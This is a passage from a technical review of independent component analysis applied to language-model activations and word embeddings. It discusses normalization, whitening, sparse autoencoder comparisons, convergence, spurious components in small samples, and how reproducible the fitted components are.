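Length alone can make every direction look heavy-tailed. Suppose that an activation is $x = rg$, where $g$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers and $r$ is a random length factor, independent of $g$. The projection on any direction $v$ is

$$z = v \cdot x = r\,(v \cdot g).$$

Since $v \cdot g$ is a standard Gaussian variable, its second moment is 1 and its fourth moment is 3. Therefore $\mathbb{E}[z^2] = \mathbb{E}[r^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}[z^4] = 3\,\mathbb{E}[r^4]$, and the excess kurtosis is

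$$\kappa = \frac{3\,\mathbb{E}[r^4]}{(\mathbb{E}[r^2])^2} - 3 .$$

This is zero if $r$ is constant and positive if $r$ varies at all. It does not depend on the direction $v$, so all directions are equally heavy-tailed. The same was true in the earlier example of a shared random factor $V$, which corresponds to $r^2$ here.

If one token in 1,000 has an activation vector 50 times longer than the others, then $\mathbb{E}[r^2] = 0.999 + 2.5 = 3.499$ and $\mathbb{E}[r^4] = 0.999 + 6{,}250 = 6{,}250.999$. The excess kurtosis is then about 1,529 in every direction, compared with 3 for a Laplace source. Whitening does not reduce this kurtosis, because it rescales directions, and rescaling a projection leaves its kurtosis unchanged.

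Dividing each activation by its own length removes $r$ completely. What remains is $g/\|g\|$, a vector spread evenly over the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. For such vectors $\mathbb{E}[z^2] = 1/d$ and $\mathbb{E}[z^4] = 3/(d(d+2))$, so

$$\kappa = \frac{3d}{d+2} - 3 = -\frac{6}{d+2},$$

or about −0.008 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small. The projections are almost exactly Gaussian.

The long tokens in this example can point in any direction, whereas real massive activations lie along a few fixed directions, so the example isolates only one mechanism. For comparison, suppose the long tokens all lie along a single direction $u$ but are still one in 1,000 and 50 times the typical length. The table gives the excess kurtosis for both cases in 768 dimensions. "Average overlap" means a direction whose squared dot product with $u$ is 1/768, the mean for random directions.

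| Where the long tokens point | Direction of projection | Raw activations | After row normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | Any | 1,529 | −0.008 |
| Along $u$ | $u$ itself | 994 | 186 |
| Along $u$ | Average overlap with $u$ | 506 | −0.01 |

One fixed direction, $u$, is enough to give most random directions heavy tails, because most of them overlap with it slightly. Row normalization removes these tails and reduces $u$'s share of the variance from 71% to 0.2%. The projection on $u$ stays heavy-tailed, and ICA could still return $u$ as a component. That component would be a real axis of the data, though perhaps an uninteresting one that only marks the first token of each passage.

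Liu and Han compare the kurtosis of random directions, SAE directions and independent components by projecting normalized activations onto each. This is sensible, because with raw activations, random directions could have high kurtosis only because of the activations' lengths. But it also means that the random directions look nearly Gaussian partly because of the normalization.

### The order of the steps

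The procedure first divides each activation by its length, then subtracts the mean, whitens and rotates. With $K$ as the whitening matrix and $W$ as the rotation that FastICA finds, the scores of an activation $x$ are

$$s = WK\left(\frac{x}{\max(\|x\|, \epsilon)} - \mu\right).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\mu$ is the mean of the activations after each is scaled to length 1.

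Centring the raw activations before dividing by length would give a different result, because a few tokens with very long activations can pull the mean far from all the others. Delisle and Tan's figures for Qwen-2.5-7B allow a rough estimate of this effect. About 1.9% of tokens have extremely long activations. If these form a single cluster along PC1, the cluster must lie about 15,000 units from the ordinary tokens to account for the variance. It would then pull the mean about 280 units from the ordinary tokens, whose spread outside PC1 is at most about 70 units. Dividing by length after subtracting that mean would pack the ordinary tokens into a narrow cone, typically within about 14 degrees of a common axis. If every activation is first scaled to length 1, the same 1.9% of tokens can move the mean by less than 0.04.

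When Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen, they tried subtracting the mean activation, then subtracting each vector's average coordinate and dividing the vector by its length. With this preprocessing, the reconstruction error outside PC1 was 47% higher than without it. The narrow cone is a plausible cause, although they did not test this.

Whitening before normalizing would also cause problems. Tokens with long activation vectors would dominate the covariance matrix from which $K$ is computed. Dividing the whitened vectors by their lengths would then generally leave them without the identity covariance that the FastICA update relies on.

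Row normalization discards each activation's length, so an activation and its double get identical scores, and no component can respond to length alone. It also makes the scores a non-linear function of the original activation. Suppose a feature contributes 3 units along its direction and everything else in the activation contributes 10 units at right angles to it. After normalization, the projection on the feature's direction is $3/\sqrt{109} \approx 0.29$. If the rest grows to 20 units, the projection falls to 0.15, although the feature has not changed. Doubling the feature to 6 units with the rest at 10 raises the projection only to 0.51, a factor of 1.8. A component score therefore measures how prominent a property is relative to everything else in the activation.

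Row normalization discards the length of each activation vector, which is a small loss for many purposes. In models where each attention module and MLP rescales its input before using it, these modules respond mainly to the direction of the residual stream. Length still affects the model indirectly, because a module's output changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one.

Liu and Han normalized the activations for practical reasons, because raw activations are very uneven and work on steering models treats directions as the meaningful objects. They report being surprised that FastICA then usually converged in fewer iterations and on more layers.

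### The cost of whitening

Whitening gives every principal direction a variance of 1, so a direction with a variance of 100 shrinks by a factor of 10, and one with a variance of 0.01 grows by a factor of 10. If the small direction contains mostly noise, that noise now has as much weight in FastICA's search as the largest direction in the data. The ratio of signal to noise within the direction does not change, but the whitened data no longer shows that the direction's variance was once negligible. Since $R = WK$, a component that relies on low-variance directions has a long reading direction, and tiny changes in the activation can produce large changes in its score.

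Estimation error adds to this, because investigators have to estimate the covariance from a sample. Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, used 32,768 activations to estimate the covariance of a layer of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices, implies that directions that should all have a variance of 1 after whitening would have variances between about 0.62 and 1.85 on new data, even if the samples were independent and had no heavy tails. With the million activations that Liu and Han use, the range narrows to between 0.91 and 1.10. Real activations are dependent and heavy-tailed, so the true errors are probably larger in both cases.

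One remedy is an eigenvalue floor, which means dividing by $\sqrt{\lambda_i + \varepsilon}$ instead of $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along principal direction $i$. Directions with variance well above $\varepsilon$ end up with a variance close to 1, and those with variance well below it end up with a small variance. Another remedy is to keep only the $m$ directions of largest variance and fit $m$ components. Both remedies may miss a rare but meaningful feature, because such a feature can also have low variance.

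Even a small eigenvalue floor can change whitening considerably. Delisle and Tan set theirs at one ten-thousandth of the largest eigenvalue. In Qwen, the 3,583 directions other than PC1 together hold only about 0.11% of the variance, so at most 11 of them can lie above the floor. The transformation therefore shrinks PC1 and leaves most other directions in roughly their original proportions, which is much closer to removing PC1 than to full whitening.

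### Whitening before training an SAE

Sarawatula and Klindt tested whether SAEs learn better from whitened activations. They first simulated two sparse sources mixed in two dimensions and tried every pair of dictionary angles on a fine grid. The sparsest dictionaries matched the true source directions only after whitening. This simulation is close to the problem that ICA solves, with as many sources as dimensions, so it provides little evidence about superposition.

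Their main experiment used layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They trained ReLU SAEs, which use the sparsity penalty described earlier, and TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ strongest entries on each token. Dictionaries had 16,384 or 65,536 entries, with three penalty strengths for ReLU SAEs and two values of $k$ for TopK SAEs. This gave 20 pairs of SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, with one SAE in each pair using whitening and the other not. In the whitened runs, the encoder received whitened activations, and they reversed the whitening before computing the reconstruction loss.

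They scored the results on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs. Sparse probing measures how well a classifier does using only the best dictionary entry. Spurious correlation removal deletes 20 entries linked to a confounding property, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether deleting 20 entries linked to one class harms the classifier for that class more than the others. In the last row of the table, a score of 1 means the model predicts as well from reconstructions as from its own activations.

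| Measure | ReLU, plain | ReLU, whitened | TopK, plain | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Preserved model performance | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |

The probing gain of about 5.5 percentage points is the most convincing result because it appears in both types of SAE. The other two tests improved only for ReLU SAEs. Sarawatula and Klindt report a 372% gain in targeted probe perturbation, but the original score was close to zero, and the whitened ReLU SAEs still did worse than TopK SAEs without whitening. In the last row, the scores fell only slightly, but the shortfall from a perfect score more than doubled for ReLU SAEs and roughly tripled for TopK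 SAEs. The researchers suggest this may be because whitening gives noise directions the same importance as informative ones, so the SAE may use part of its capacity to reconstruct noise.

Delisle and Tan came to preprocessing from a different problem: the usual scores for SAEs can be misleading when PC1 dominates. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, with four times as many entries as dimensions and 64 active entries per token. Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance. The fraction of variance that an SAE leaves unexplained (FVU) then splits into two parts:

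$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} .$$

"Content" here means everything outside PC1. SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so when $w_1$ is close to 1, they explain nearly all of the total variance even if they reconstruct the content poorly. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the content variance.

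The dictionary entries that looked most important were also the least reproducible. Delisle and Tan ranked entries by how much the model's loss rose when they deleted one, then looked for matching entries in SAEs trained from other random starting points. In the five worst-affected models, between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 entries had no match on average, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 entries chosen at random. This happens because, for any direction $u$ perpendicular to PC1, two entries tilted equally towards $u$ and away from it add up to a multiple of PC1, since their $u$ parts cancel. Each training run can use a different $u$, and so build PC1 from different entries. Deleting one of these entries leaves the other's $u$ part uncancelled, which raises the loss a lot. FastICA would tend to keep a heavy-tailed direction like this as a single component, since mixtures look more Gaussian.

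Their remedy, called bypass, subtracts PC1 from the activations before training and adds it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the proportion of top-50 entries with a match in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Content error fell by 0.8–33.9% across models, with the largest drop in Qwen. The extra prediction loss from using reconstructions also fell, by 44% in Qwen and by 0.6–11% in the other models with a full comparison.

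In a separate comparison, Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on whitened activations, using the floor described above. Each cell in the next table gives the result without whitening, then with it. Model loss is the model's prediction loss when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions.

| Model | Content error | Total error | Model loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.137 → 0.134 | 0.0043 → 0.0049 | 4.114 → 4.136 |
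| Pythia-1.4B | 0.221 → 0.218 | 0.0091 → 0.0095 | 3.196 → 3.202 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.323 → 0.196 | 0.0004 → 0.0010 | 2.505 → 2.465 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.198 → 0.200 | 0.044 → 0.049 | 3.042 → 3.041 |

Whitening therefore worsens total reconstruction in both studies. In Qwen, it multiplied the total error by 2.4, and the formula above implies that about three quarters of the new total lies along PC1. The SAE reconstructed PC1 less accurately and the rest of the activation more accurately. With the same number of coefficients, bypass gave roughly the same content error as whitening in all four models, without the large rise in total error. Model loss was lower with bypass than with whitening in three of the models and equal in Qwen.

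Whitening clearly worsened average model loss in Sarawatula and Klindt's study, but in the later comparison it improved loss for Qwen, barely changed it for Gemma and slightly worsened it for the other two models. The experiments used different dictionary sizes, amounts of data and eigenvalue floors, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Qwen also had the most room to benefit from whitening because its PC1 was by far the most dominant.

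The probing results also seem to conflict. Delisle and Tan found that bypass changed average probing accuracy by less than one percentage point when classifiers used 20 entries. With a single entry, as in the earlier study, accuracy fell by 0.1 points in Pythia-160M and 0.7 points in Gemma-2-2B, the two models in which whitening had apparently produced gains of more than five points. But these probes tested bypass rather than whitening, on fewer tasks and at slightly different layers. If both results hold, removing PC1 does not explain the probing gain from whitening. The gain more likely comes from rebalancing the thousands of smaller directions, which bypass leaves unchanged and ICA always rebalances before finding a rotation.

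## When can a fitted component be trusted?

FastICA returns a set of directions for almost any table of numbers, including random noise, so its output needs checking before anyone interprets it. The algorithm may have stopped before a direction converged. A second run, or a second sample of text, may give a different direction. A direction may also recur in every run on one sample only because of chance patterns in that sample. These failures need separate tests, because a component that passes one test can fail the others.

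### Convergence

Liu and Han judge convergence by LIM, which measures how far each component moved in the last iteration, with a threshold of $10^{-4}$. On the usual definition of movement, a component passes if its last step turned it by less than 0.81 degrees. A component that passes may still be far from its final direction. If every step is 10% shorter than the one before, a component that has just turned by 0.81 degrees could still turn another 7.3 degrees. FastICA's steps usually shrink much faster than this near a clear optimum, so the problem mainly affects components that converge slowly.

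Liu and Han first apply the conventional strict rule, which requires every component's LIM value to fall below the threshold within the iteration budget. If a layer fails, they still accept it if the 95th percentile of its LIM values is no higher than the threshold. This allows up to 38 of 768 components in GPT-2 Small, or 115 of 2,304 in a full fit of Gemma 2 2B, to remain unconverged. They keep these components but flag them as unstable, and avoid using them as primary evidence for claims that depend on convergence.

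If a layer fails both rules, they halve the number of components and fit again. For GPT-2 Small the sequence is 768, 384, 192, 96, 48 and 24, and it stops there because the next halving would give 12, below their minimum of 16. Standard FastICA software fits fewer components by first discarding the principal directions with the least variance. The refit therefore searches a smaller space and can return different directions, so it is not equivalent to dropping half of the original components.

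Halving seems to have been common in Gemma. Liu and Han inspected 50 randomly chosen Gemma components, of which 47 came from residual-stream layers, and the highest index among the 47 was 890. If most layers had kept all 2,304 components, about half the indices should have been above 1,151.

Liu and Han tested the first two measures, row normalization and the fallback rule, by fitting the 12 residual-stream layers of GPT-2 Small on samples of five sizes. The table shows how many layers they accepted.

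| Rows in the sample | Raw, strict rule | Normalized, strict rule | Raw, with fallback | Normalized, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million rows, normalization raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 8, and the more lenient fallback rule raised it to 10. The paper's headline figure, a 400% increase in accepted layers, includes the two layers added by the fallback. The total number of iterations fell by 21.5%, from 3,492 to 2,741.

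Convergence means only that FastICA has reached a stable solution for the data rows it received. The first row of the table is the most informative here. Under the strict rule, normalized fits converged in 9 layers on 1,000 data rows and in only 8 layers on a million. With the fallback, the larger sample did slightly better, at 10 layers against 9. But 1,000 data rows are barely more than the 768 dimensions, and too few to expect to recover 768 meaningful directions. Even the whitening would be badly wrong. By the same random-matrix calculation as for Gemma earlier, directions with a variance of 1 in the sample would have variances between about 0.28 and 65 on new data, even assuming well-behaved, independent rows.

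### Non-Gaussian directions in pure noise

Small samples probably converge so easily because they contain many directions that look extremely non-Gaussian by accident. Take a whitened table with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. Every column has a variance of 1, so the squares of all the entries add up to $nd$, and the average row has a squared length of $d$. Now choose the direction that points at one such row. The row's own projection on it is $\sqrt{d}$, or 27.7 standard deviations when $d = 768$. That one row adds

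$$\frac{(\sqrt{d})^4}{n} = \frac{d^2}{n}$$

to the average fourth power. With 1,000 rows this is 590, so the direction has an excess kurtosis of at least 587, whatever the data are. With a million rows of Gaussian noise, its excess kurtosis is only 0.59.

The log-cosh contrast gives extreme values less weight, but it does not remove the problem in small samples. With 1,000 rows of Gaussian noise, the mean of $\log\cosh$ along the accidental direction is about 0.13, compared with 0.375 for a Gaussian variable and 0.338 for a Laplace variable, so the direction looks much less Gaussian than a true Laplace source. With a million rows, the mean is only about 0.0002 below the Gaussian value.

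Brain researchers who use ICA have met this problem many times. Särelä and Vigário (2003), in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, warned that the method produces spike-like signals when there are too few samples or too much noise, and demonstrated this on artificial signals and magnetic recordings of the brain. The equivalent in functional MRI is a map with intense weights in one small cluster of voxels and weights near zero everywhere else. *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome* treats such maps as potential overfitting, a particular concern when researchers extract 70 or more components.

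Small samples can make other measures misleading, not just kurtosis. *High dimensionality* (2019) proves that if a dataset has $n$ points and at least $n - 1$ variables, then for any two-dimensional arrangement of $n$ points that are not all on one line, some projection of the data is similar to it. The paper demonstrates this with 400 photographs of faces, each with 10,304 pixels. In such a dataset, a projection that shows two neat groups or an outlier is not evidence that the data contains groups or outliers.

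*Projection pursuit in high dimensions* (Bickel, Kur and Nadler, 2018) studies projections of Gaussian data without any structure as the number of dimensions and the number of samples grow together. If the ratio of dimensions to samples grows without limit, then for any distribution, some projection of the data approximates it. If the ratio settles at a fixed positive value, only some non-Gaussian distributions remain possible. If the ratio tends to zero, all projections become Gaussian. The paper lists ICA among the methods that these limits affect. For GPT-2 Small, the ratio is 0.77 with 1,000 rows and 0.0008 with a million, so the larger sample is much closer to the safe case, where the ratio tends to zero.

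The components that Liu and Han inspected in GPT-2 Small have much heavier tails than the single-row artefact would produce. In their random sample of 50, the median excess kurtosis is 23.5 and all but one component have a value of at least 3, compared with 0.59 for a direction aimed at one row of noise. However, this comparison assumes that rows are independent, and tokens from the same document are not. A document that repeats a line of boilerplate can supply many nearly identical rows. A direction aimed at ten identical rows would have an excess kurtosis of about 6, and one aimed at a hundred would have about 58, which is higher than in 37 of the 50 components. Liu and Han's million rows come from 10,000 documents, an average of 100 rows each, so a direction could have very heavy tails and describe little more than one document.

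### How much data FastICA needs

FastICA can also miss a real direction. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) studied the simplest case, in which only one direction $v$ differs from Gaussian noise. Along $v$, each data point is the sum of noise and a shift of fixed size, which is positive or negative with equal probability. They whitened the data so that variance could not reveal $v$, then tested whether FastICA could find $v$ from a random starting direction.

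With $n = d^2$ samples, the algorithm did not find the true direction $v$. The overlap $|w \cdot v|$ between its estimate $w$ and $v$ stayed near $1/\sqrt{d}$, as it typically would for a random guess. With $n = d^{3.2}$, the estimate improved slowly and erratically, and with $n = d^4$, the algorithm found the direction within a few steps. Ricci and colleagues also proved that about $d^4$ samples are enough to recover the direction almost perfectly in one step, and that with far fewer samples, the overlap after that step tends to zero as $d$ grows.

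A rough calculation explains the fourth power. As the kurtosis example showed earlier, each FastICA step cubes the overlap with a source. The overlap starts near $d^{-1/2}$, so the first step contains a signal of about $d^{-3/2}$. Each of the $d$ coordinates in that step is an average over $n$ samples and has an error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which gives a total error of about $\sqrt{d/n}$. The signal is larger than the error when

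$$d^{-3/2} > \sqrt{d/n}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n > d^4 .$$

For 768 dimensions, $d^4$ is about 348 billion samples, and for 2,304 dimensions it is 28 trillion. This sample requirement is largely due to a weakness of the algorithm. An exhaustive search could detect the direction with a number of samples proportional to $d$, but would take impossibly long. Methods that run in a reasonable time need about $d^2$ samples, and researchers have proposed a way of choosing FastICA's starting direction that reduces its requirement to that level.

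The next table therefore compares Liu and Han's sample sizes with $d^2$. Its last column gives the excess kurtosis of a direction aimed at one average row of Gaussian noise. The last two rows show the effect of halving in Gemma.

| Fit | Rows $n$ | $d^2$ | $n/d^2$ | Accidental excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 768 components | 1,000 | 590,000 | 0.002 | 587 |
| GPT-2 Small, 768 components | 1,000,000 | 590,000 | 1.7 | 0.59 |
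| Gemma 2 2B, 2,304 components | 1,000,000 | 5,308,000 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 1,152 components | 1,000,000 | 1,327,000 | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 576 components | 1,000,000 | 332,000 | 3.0 | 0.33 |

A million rows are more than $d^2$ for GPT-2 Small, but less than a fifth of $d^2$ for a full fit of Gemma. Halving the number of components, $d$, quadruples the ratio of rows to $d^2$. *Suppression of overlearning in independent component analysis*, a study of electrical recordings of the brain, makes the similar point that ICA may be less prone to false components in fewer dimensions. Liu and Han introduced halving to get difficult layers to converge. It probably also makes the remaining components more reliable, but it risks losing low-variance features.

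These sample sizes are all far below $d^4$, but real data seem to be easier than the one-direction model. Ricci and colleagues ran FastICA on small patches of ImageNet photographs. With $2d$ patches the algorithm made no progress, but with $2d^2$ it found a non-Gaussian direction from the start, much sooner than their theory predicts. They suggest this is because images are more strongly non-Gaussian than the model. Heavy tails alone do not seem to explain the result, since the model with a Laplace-distributed source still needed about $d^4$ samples.

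Language-model activations may have a similar advantage. If there are hundreds of non-Gaussian sources, a random starting direction only needs to be close to any one of them. With 768 perpendicular sources in the whitened space, its overlap with the nearest source is typically about 0.12, compared with 0.036 for a source chosen in advance. The signal depends on the cube of the overlap, so the larger overlap reduces the number of rows needed in the rough calculation from 348 billion to about 250 million.

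The sources may also be stronger than the hidden direction in the model, which has an excess kurtosis between −2 and 0. The median for the inspected GPT-2 components is 23.5. With a kurtosis contrast, a signal 12 times as strong would need about 1/140 as many rows, or roughly two million. That is close to the size of Liu and Han's samples, but the estimate is weak evidence because it ignores constant factors, the extra sampling error from heavy tails, and the difference between kurtosis and log-cosh. The reduction is much smaller for weak sources, so a fit could recover the strongest directions well and fill the rest of the basis with directions that mean little.

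### Repeating the fit

One way to tell these apart is to run ICA again and see which directions reappear. If ICA's assumptions held, two successful fits on enough data would agree except in the order and signs of their components, by the uniqueness theorem that Forré sets out. Because the order and signs can differ, an investigator has to match each component with its closest counterpart in the other fit, usually by the absolute correlation between their scores. When both fits use the same whitening, this correlation is the absolute dot product of the two components' rows of $W$. For two unrelated rotations in 768 dimensions, a component's best match is typically about 0.12, so a match of 0.9 cannot plausibly be due to chance.

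Icasso (Himberg and Hyvärinen, 2003) applies this idea to many runs. It runs FastICA repeatedly, changing the random starting directions, resampling the data, or both, and then groups the components from all runs by absolute correlation. A reliable component produces a tight cluster with about one member from each run. Icasso scores each cluster by the average similarity among its members minus their average similarity to components outside it, and keeps the most central member as the estimate.

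Repeated runs can also indicate how many real sources there are. *An algorithm for separation of mixed sparse and Gaussian sources* describes a seven-dimensional mixture of five true sources. Extracting seven components from it gives two surplus ones with extremely low reproducibility. The paper therefore suggests extracting as many components as the data allow and using reproducibility to estimate how many are real. This would suit language models, where nobody knows the right number in advance.

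Repeating the fit from new starting directions on the same rows tests only the optimisation. A direction aimed at one unusual row is a stable solution for that sample, so FastICA could find it again from many starting points. Resampling the rows is a stricter test. If a million rows are drawn with replacement from the original million, any given row has a 37% chance of being left out, and a component that depends on it should then disappear. Fitting two separate halves of the data is stricter still, because no row appears in both. Text should be split between documents, because otherwise a repeated passage could support the same false component in both halves.

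A component that matches poorly across fits may still reflect real structure. If two sources are close to Gaussian, or if the data do not favour any particular pair of axes within a plane, two fits may return different axes for the same plane. The plane is then reproducible, although the individual components are not. Comparing components one at a time would not reveal the shared plane, and neither would labelling either axis.

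Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often learn different features when retrained, a well-documented problem. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their initial weights. For an SAE with about 131,000 entries trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did. The unmatched dictionary entries that Delisle and Tan found are consistent with these results.

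There is some reason to expect ICA to give more consistent results than an SAE. It has far fewer directions to place, and its solution is unique if its assumptions hold, whereas an SAE with a large dictionary can often divide the same activity among its entries in several ways that reconstruct it almost equally well. But if the sources are dependent or in superposition, ICA's solution is no longer guaranteed to be unique, and different runs might find different subsets or blends of the model's features. Measuring how often this happens requires repeating the fit.

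### Checks on the published components

Liu and Han record LIM for every component and vary the number of components, but they do not repeat the fit from another starting point or on separate documents. Their tests of sample size compare how many layers converge, not whether the fits found the same directions.

One check compares the kurtosis of the fitted components with that of 32,768 random directions per layer, which remain close to Gaussian. This rules out that every direction in the normalized data is heavy-tailed. It is a weaker safeguard against components that arise by chance, because FastICA searches for extreme projections, while the random directions were not selected for anything. A fairer baseline would be the kurtosis of the components FastICA finds in Gaussian noise with the same number of rows and dimensions.

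The study's best evidence that components respond as expected to new text comes from sentences that annotators wrote to test their hypotheses, some that should activate a component and similar ones that should not. For example, one component of GPT-2 Small seemed to respond to "after". In two new sentences, it had the largest absolute score of all components on that word, and its score was much smaller when "when" or "through" replaced "after". A component that was an accident of the fitting sample would be unlikely to pass this test. The test supports only the components that annotators examined. It shows that a direction responds to something predictable, but a second fit might still return a somewhat different direction that responds to the same word.

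ICA Lens' *Future projects* list suggests fitting ICA to different datasets and comparing the results in the same activation space. The aim is to find more directions than a single fit can return, but comparing two fits on similar collections of documents would also measure repeatability. The current software holds the whole activation table in memory, which limits this approach on large models. For a model with $d = 5{,}000$ dimensions, a sample of $d^2$ rows would contain 25 million activations and take up about 500 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

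## What did ICA find in word and token embeddings?

An embedding is a fixed vector that represents one word or token. Word embeddings such as GloVe and fastText come from models that learn which words tend to appear near one another in a large body of text. A language model also has an embedding table, which holds each token's initial vector. In both cases "bank" has a single vector, whether the text is about rivers or money. Having one vector per word makes embeddings the simplest case for ICA, because an investigator can judge a component by reading the words that score highest on it.

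*WordICA* by Honkela, Hyvärinen and Väyrynen (2010) applied ICA to a table of words and the contexts they occur in, before learned embeddings were common. Musil and Mareček applied it to learned embeddings in 2022, and in 2024 they used an automated word intruder test to measure how interpretable the components were. Such tests take a component's top words and add one that does not belong. If the top words are "windows", "microsoft", "linux", "unix" and "os", "hamster" should be easy to spot. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, cite Musil and Mareček's work as evidence that independent components are easier to interpret than principal components.

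### Different axes for the same vectors

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) give the most detailed comparison with PCA in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*. They trained 300-dimensional embeddings on 17 million words of English, whitened them and ran FastICA with the log-cosh contrast. The structure that remains after whitening is in the higher moments, such as skewness (how lopsided a distribution is) and kurtosis. PCA and ICA then describe the same cloud of points with different axes. The cloud has spikes along the ICA axes, and the words far out on a spike share a meaning. "Ferrari" scores high on one axis whose top word is "cars" and on another whose top word is "italian". The first few principal components mainly encode word frequency, while the independent components show no pronounced frequency bias.

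Yamagiwa and colleagues ran a word intruder test without human judges. For each axis, they took the top five words and an intruder chosen at random from words that ranked in the bottom half of that axis and the top tenth of some other axis. They divided the intruder's average distance from the five words by the average distance among the five. A ratio of 1 means the intruder is, on average, as far from the top words as they are from each other.

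In a second test, they kept only the $k$ largest scores of each word, set the others to zero and tried to solve analogies, such as matching countries to their capitals. An answer counted as correct if the right word was among the ten nearest words. They also used two other rotations as baselines. ZCA keeps the whitened vectors as close as possible to the originals, and varimax is a classical method that looks for axes on which each word has few large scores.

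| Axes | Intruder ratio | Analogies, $k=1$ | $k=10$ | $k=100$ | $k=300$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZCA | 1.04 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| PCA | 1.13 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Varimax | 1.26 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ICA | 1.57 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

With all 300 scores per word, ICA and PCA perform equally well, because a rotation leaves every distance and angle unchanged. With ten scores per word, ICA keeps about two thirds of the full accuracy on average and PCA about a quarter, but accuracy varies widely between tasks. Ten ICA scores gave 90% accuracy on the capitals of common countries, compared with 97% for all 300. On turning adjectives into adverbs, they gave only 2%, compared with 13%. The intruder ratio is computed from the embedding's own distances, so it shows that the top words of an ICA axis lie close together, which is only indirect evidence that a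 person would see a common theme.

The varimax row is more informative than it looks. For each word, varimax penalises products of squared scores on different axes, and

$$\sum_{j \neq k} y_j^2\, y_k^2 = \|y\|^4 - \sum_j y_j^4 .$$

A rotation does not change the length $\|y\|$, so minimising this penalty means maximising the sum of fourth powers. The other term in the varimax criterion leads to the same result on whitened data. Varimax on whitened embeddings is therefore ICA with a kurtosis contrast, and the gap between 1.26 and 1.57 is probably because log-cosh is less sensitive to extreme values than kurtosis.

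### Matching axes across languages

If the axes reflect meaning and not quirks of one corpus, similar axes should appear in embeddings trained on other text. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on fastText embeddings of 50,000 words each in English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, with each language's embeddings trained on its own corpus. They flipped axes so that the longer tail always had positive scores. To match English axes with Spanish ones, they took 11,965 translation pairs and, for every combination of an English and a Spanish axis, correlated the English words' scores with their translations' scores. They paired the two axes with the highest correlation, then the two with the highest correlation among those left, and so on.

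ICA axes for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants, and meals corresponded across all seven languages. The matching procedure always produces 300 pairs and favours high correlations, so some agreement is guaranteed. PCA axes, matched the same way as a control, agreed much less clearly.

Yamagiwa and colleagues measured the difference with a translation test on separate word pairs. For each English word, they found the nearest vector in the other language and counted how often it was a correct translation. The table gives the average over Spanish, French, German, Italian and Russian. Least squares and Procrustes are supervised methods that learn a map between two languages from translation pairs, and Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections. For the last column, the researchers first applied a different random linear transformation to each language's vectors.

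| Method | Original vectors | After random transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 84.7% | 55.3% |
| Procrustes | 85.0% | 18.7% |
| ICA | 19.5% | 18.6% |
| PCA | 0.9% | 0.6% |

ICA's results barely change in the last column because whitening undoes any invertible linear transformation except for a rotation, and FastICA searches for the rotation anyway. ICA is comparable only to Procrustes, and only on the distorted vectors, although Yamagiwa and colleagues describe it as comparable to the supervised methods. On the original vectors, ICA finds fewer than a quarter as many translations. It is still far better than PCA, so the languages do share axes, but not closely enough for good translation.

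ICA was more accurate, at 43.3%, on a second set of fastText embeddings that its creators had already aligned across languages. The alignment is unlikely to have helped, although Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest it did. In their own control, ICA's accuracy was the same after random transformations had destroyed the alignment. Another difference between the two sets, perhaps in their training text, is a better explanation.

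The shared axes are also unlikely to be chance directions. The components' median excess kurtosis is 30 in English and 12 in Chinese, the lowest of the seven languages. By the earlier calculation for activations, a direction aimed at a single row of noise would reach only 1.8 with this many words and dimensions. A chance axis would also have to recur in separately trained embeddings.

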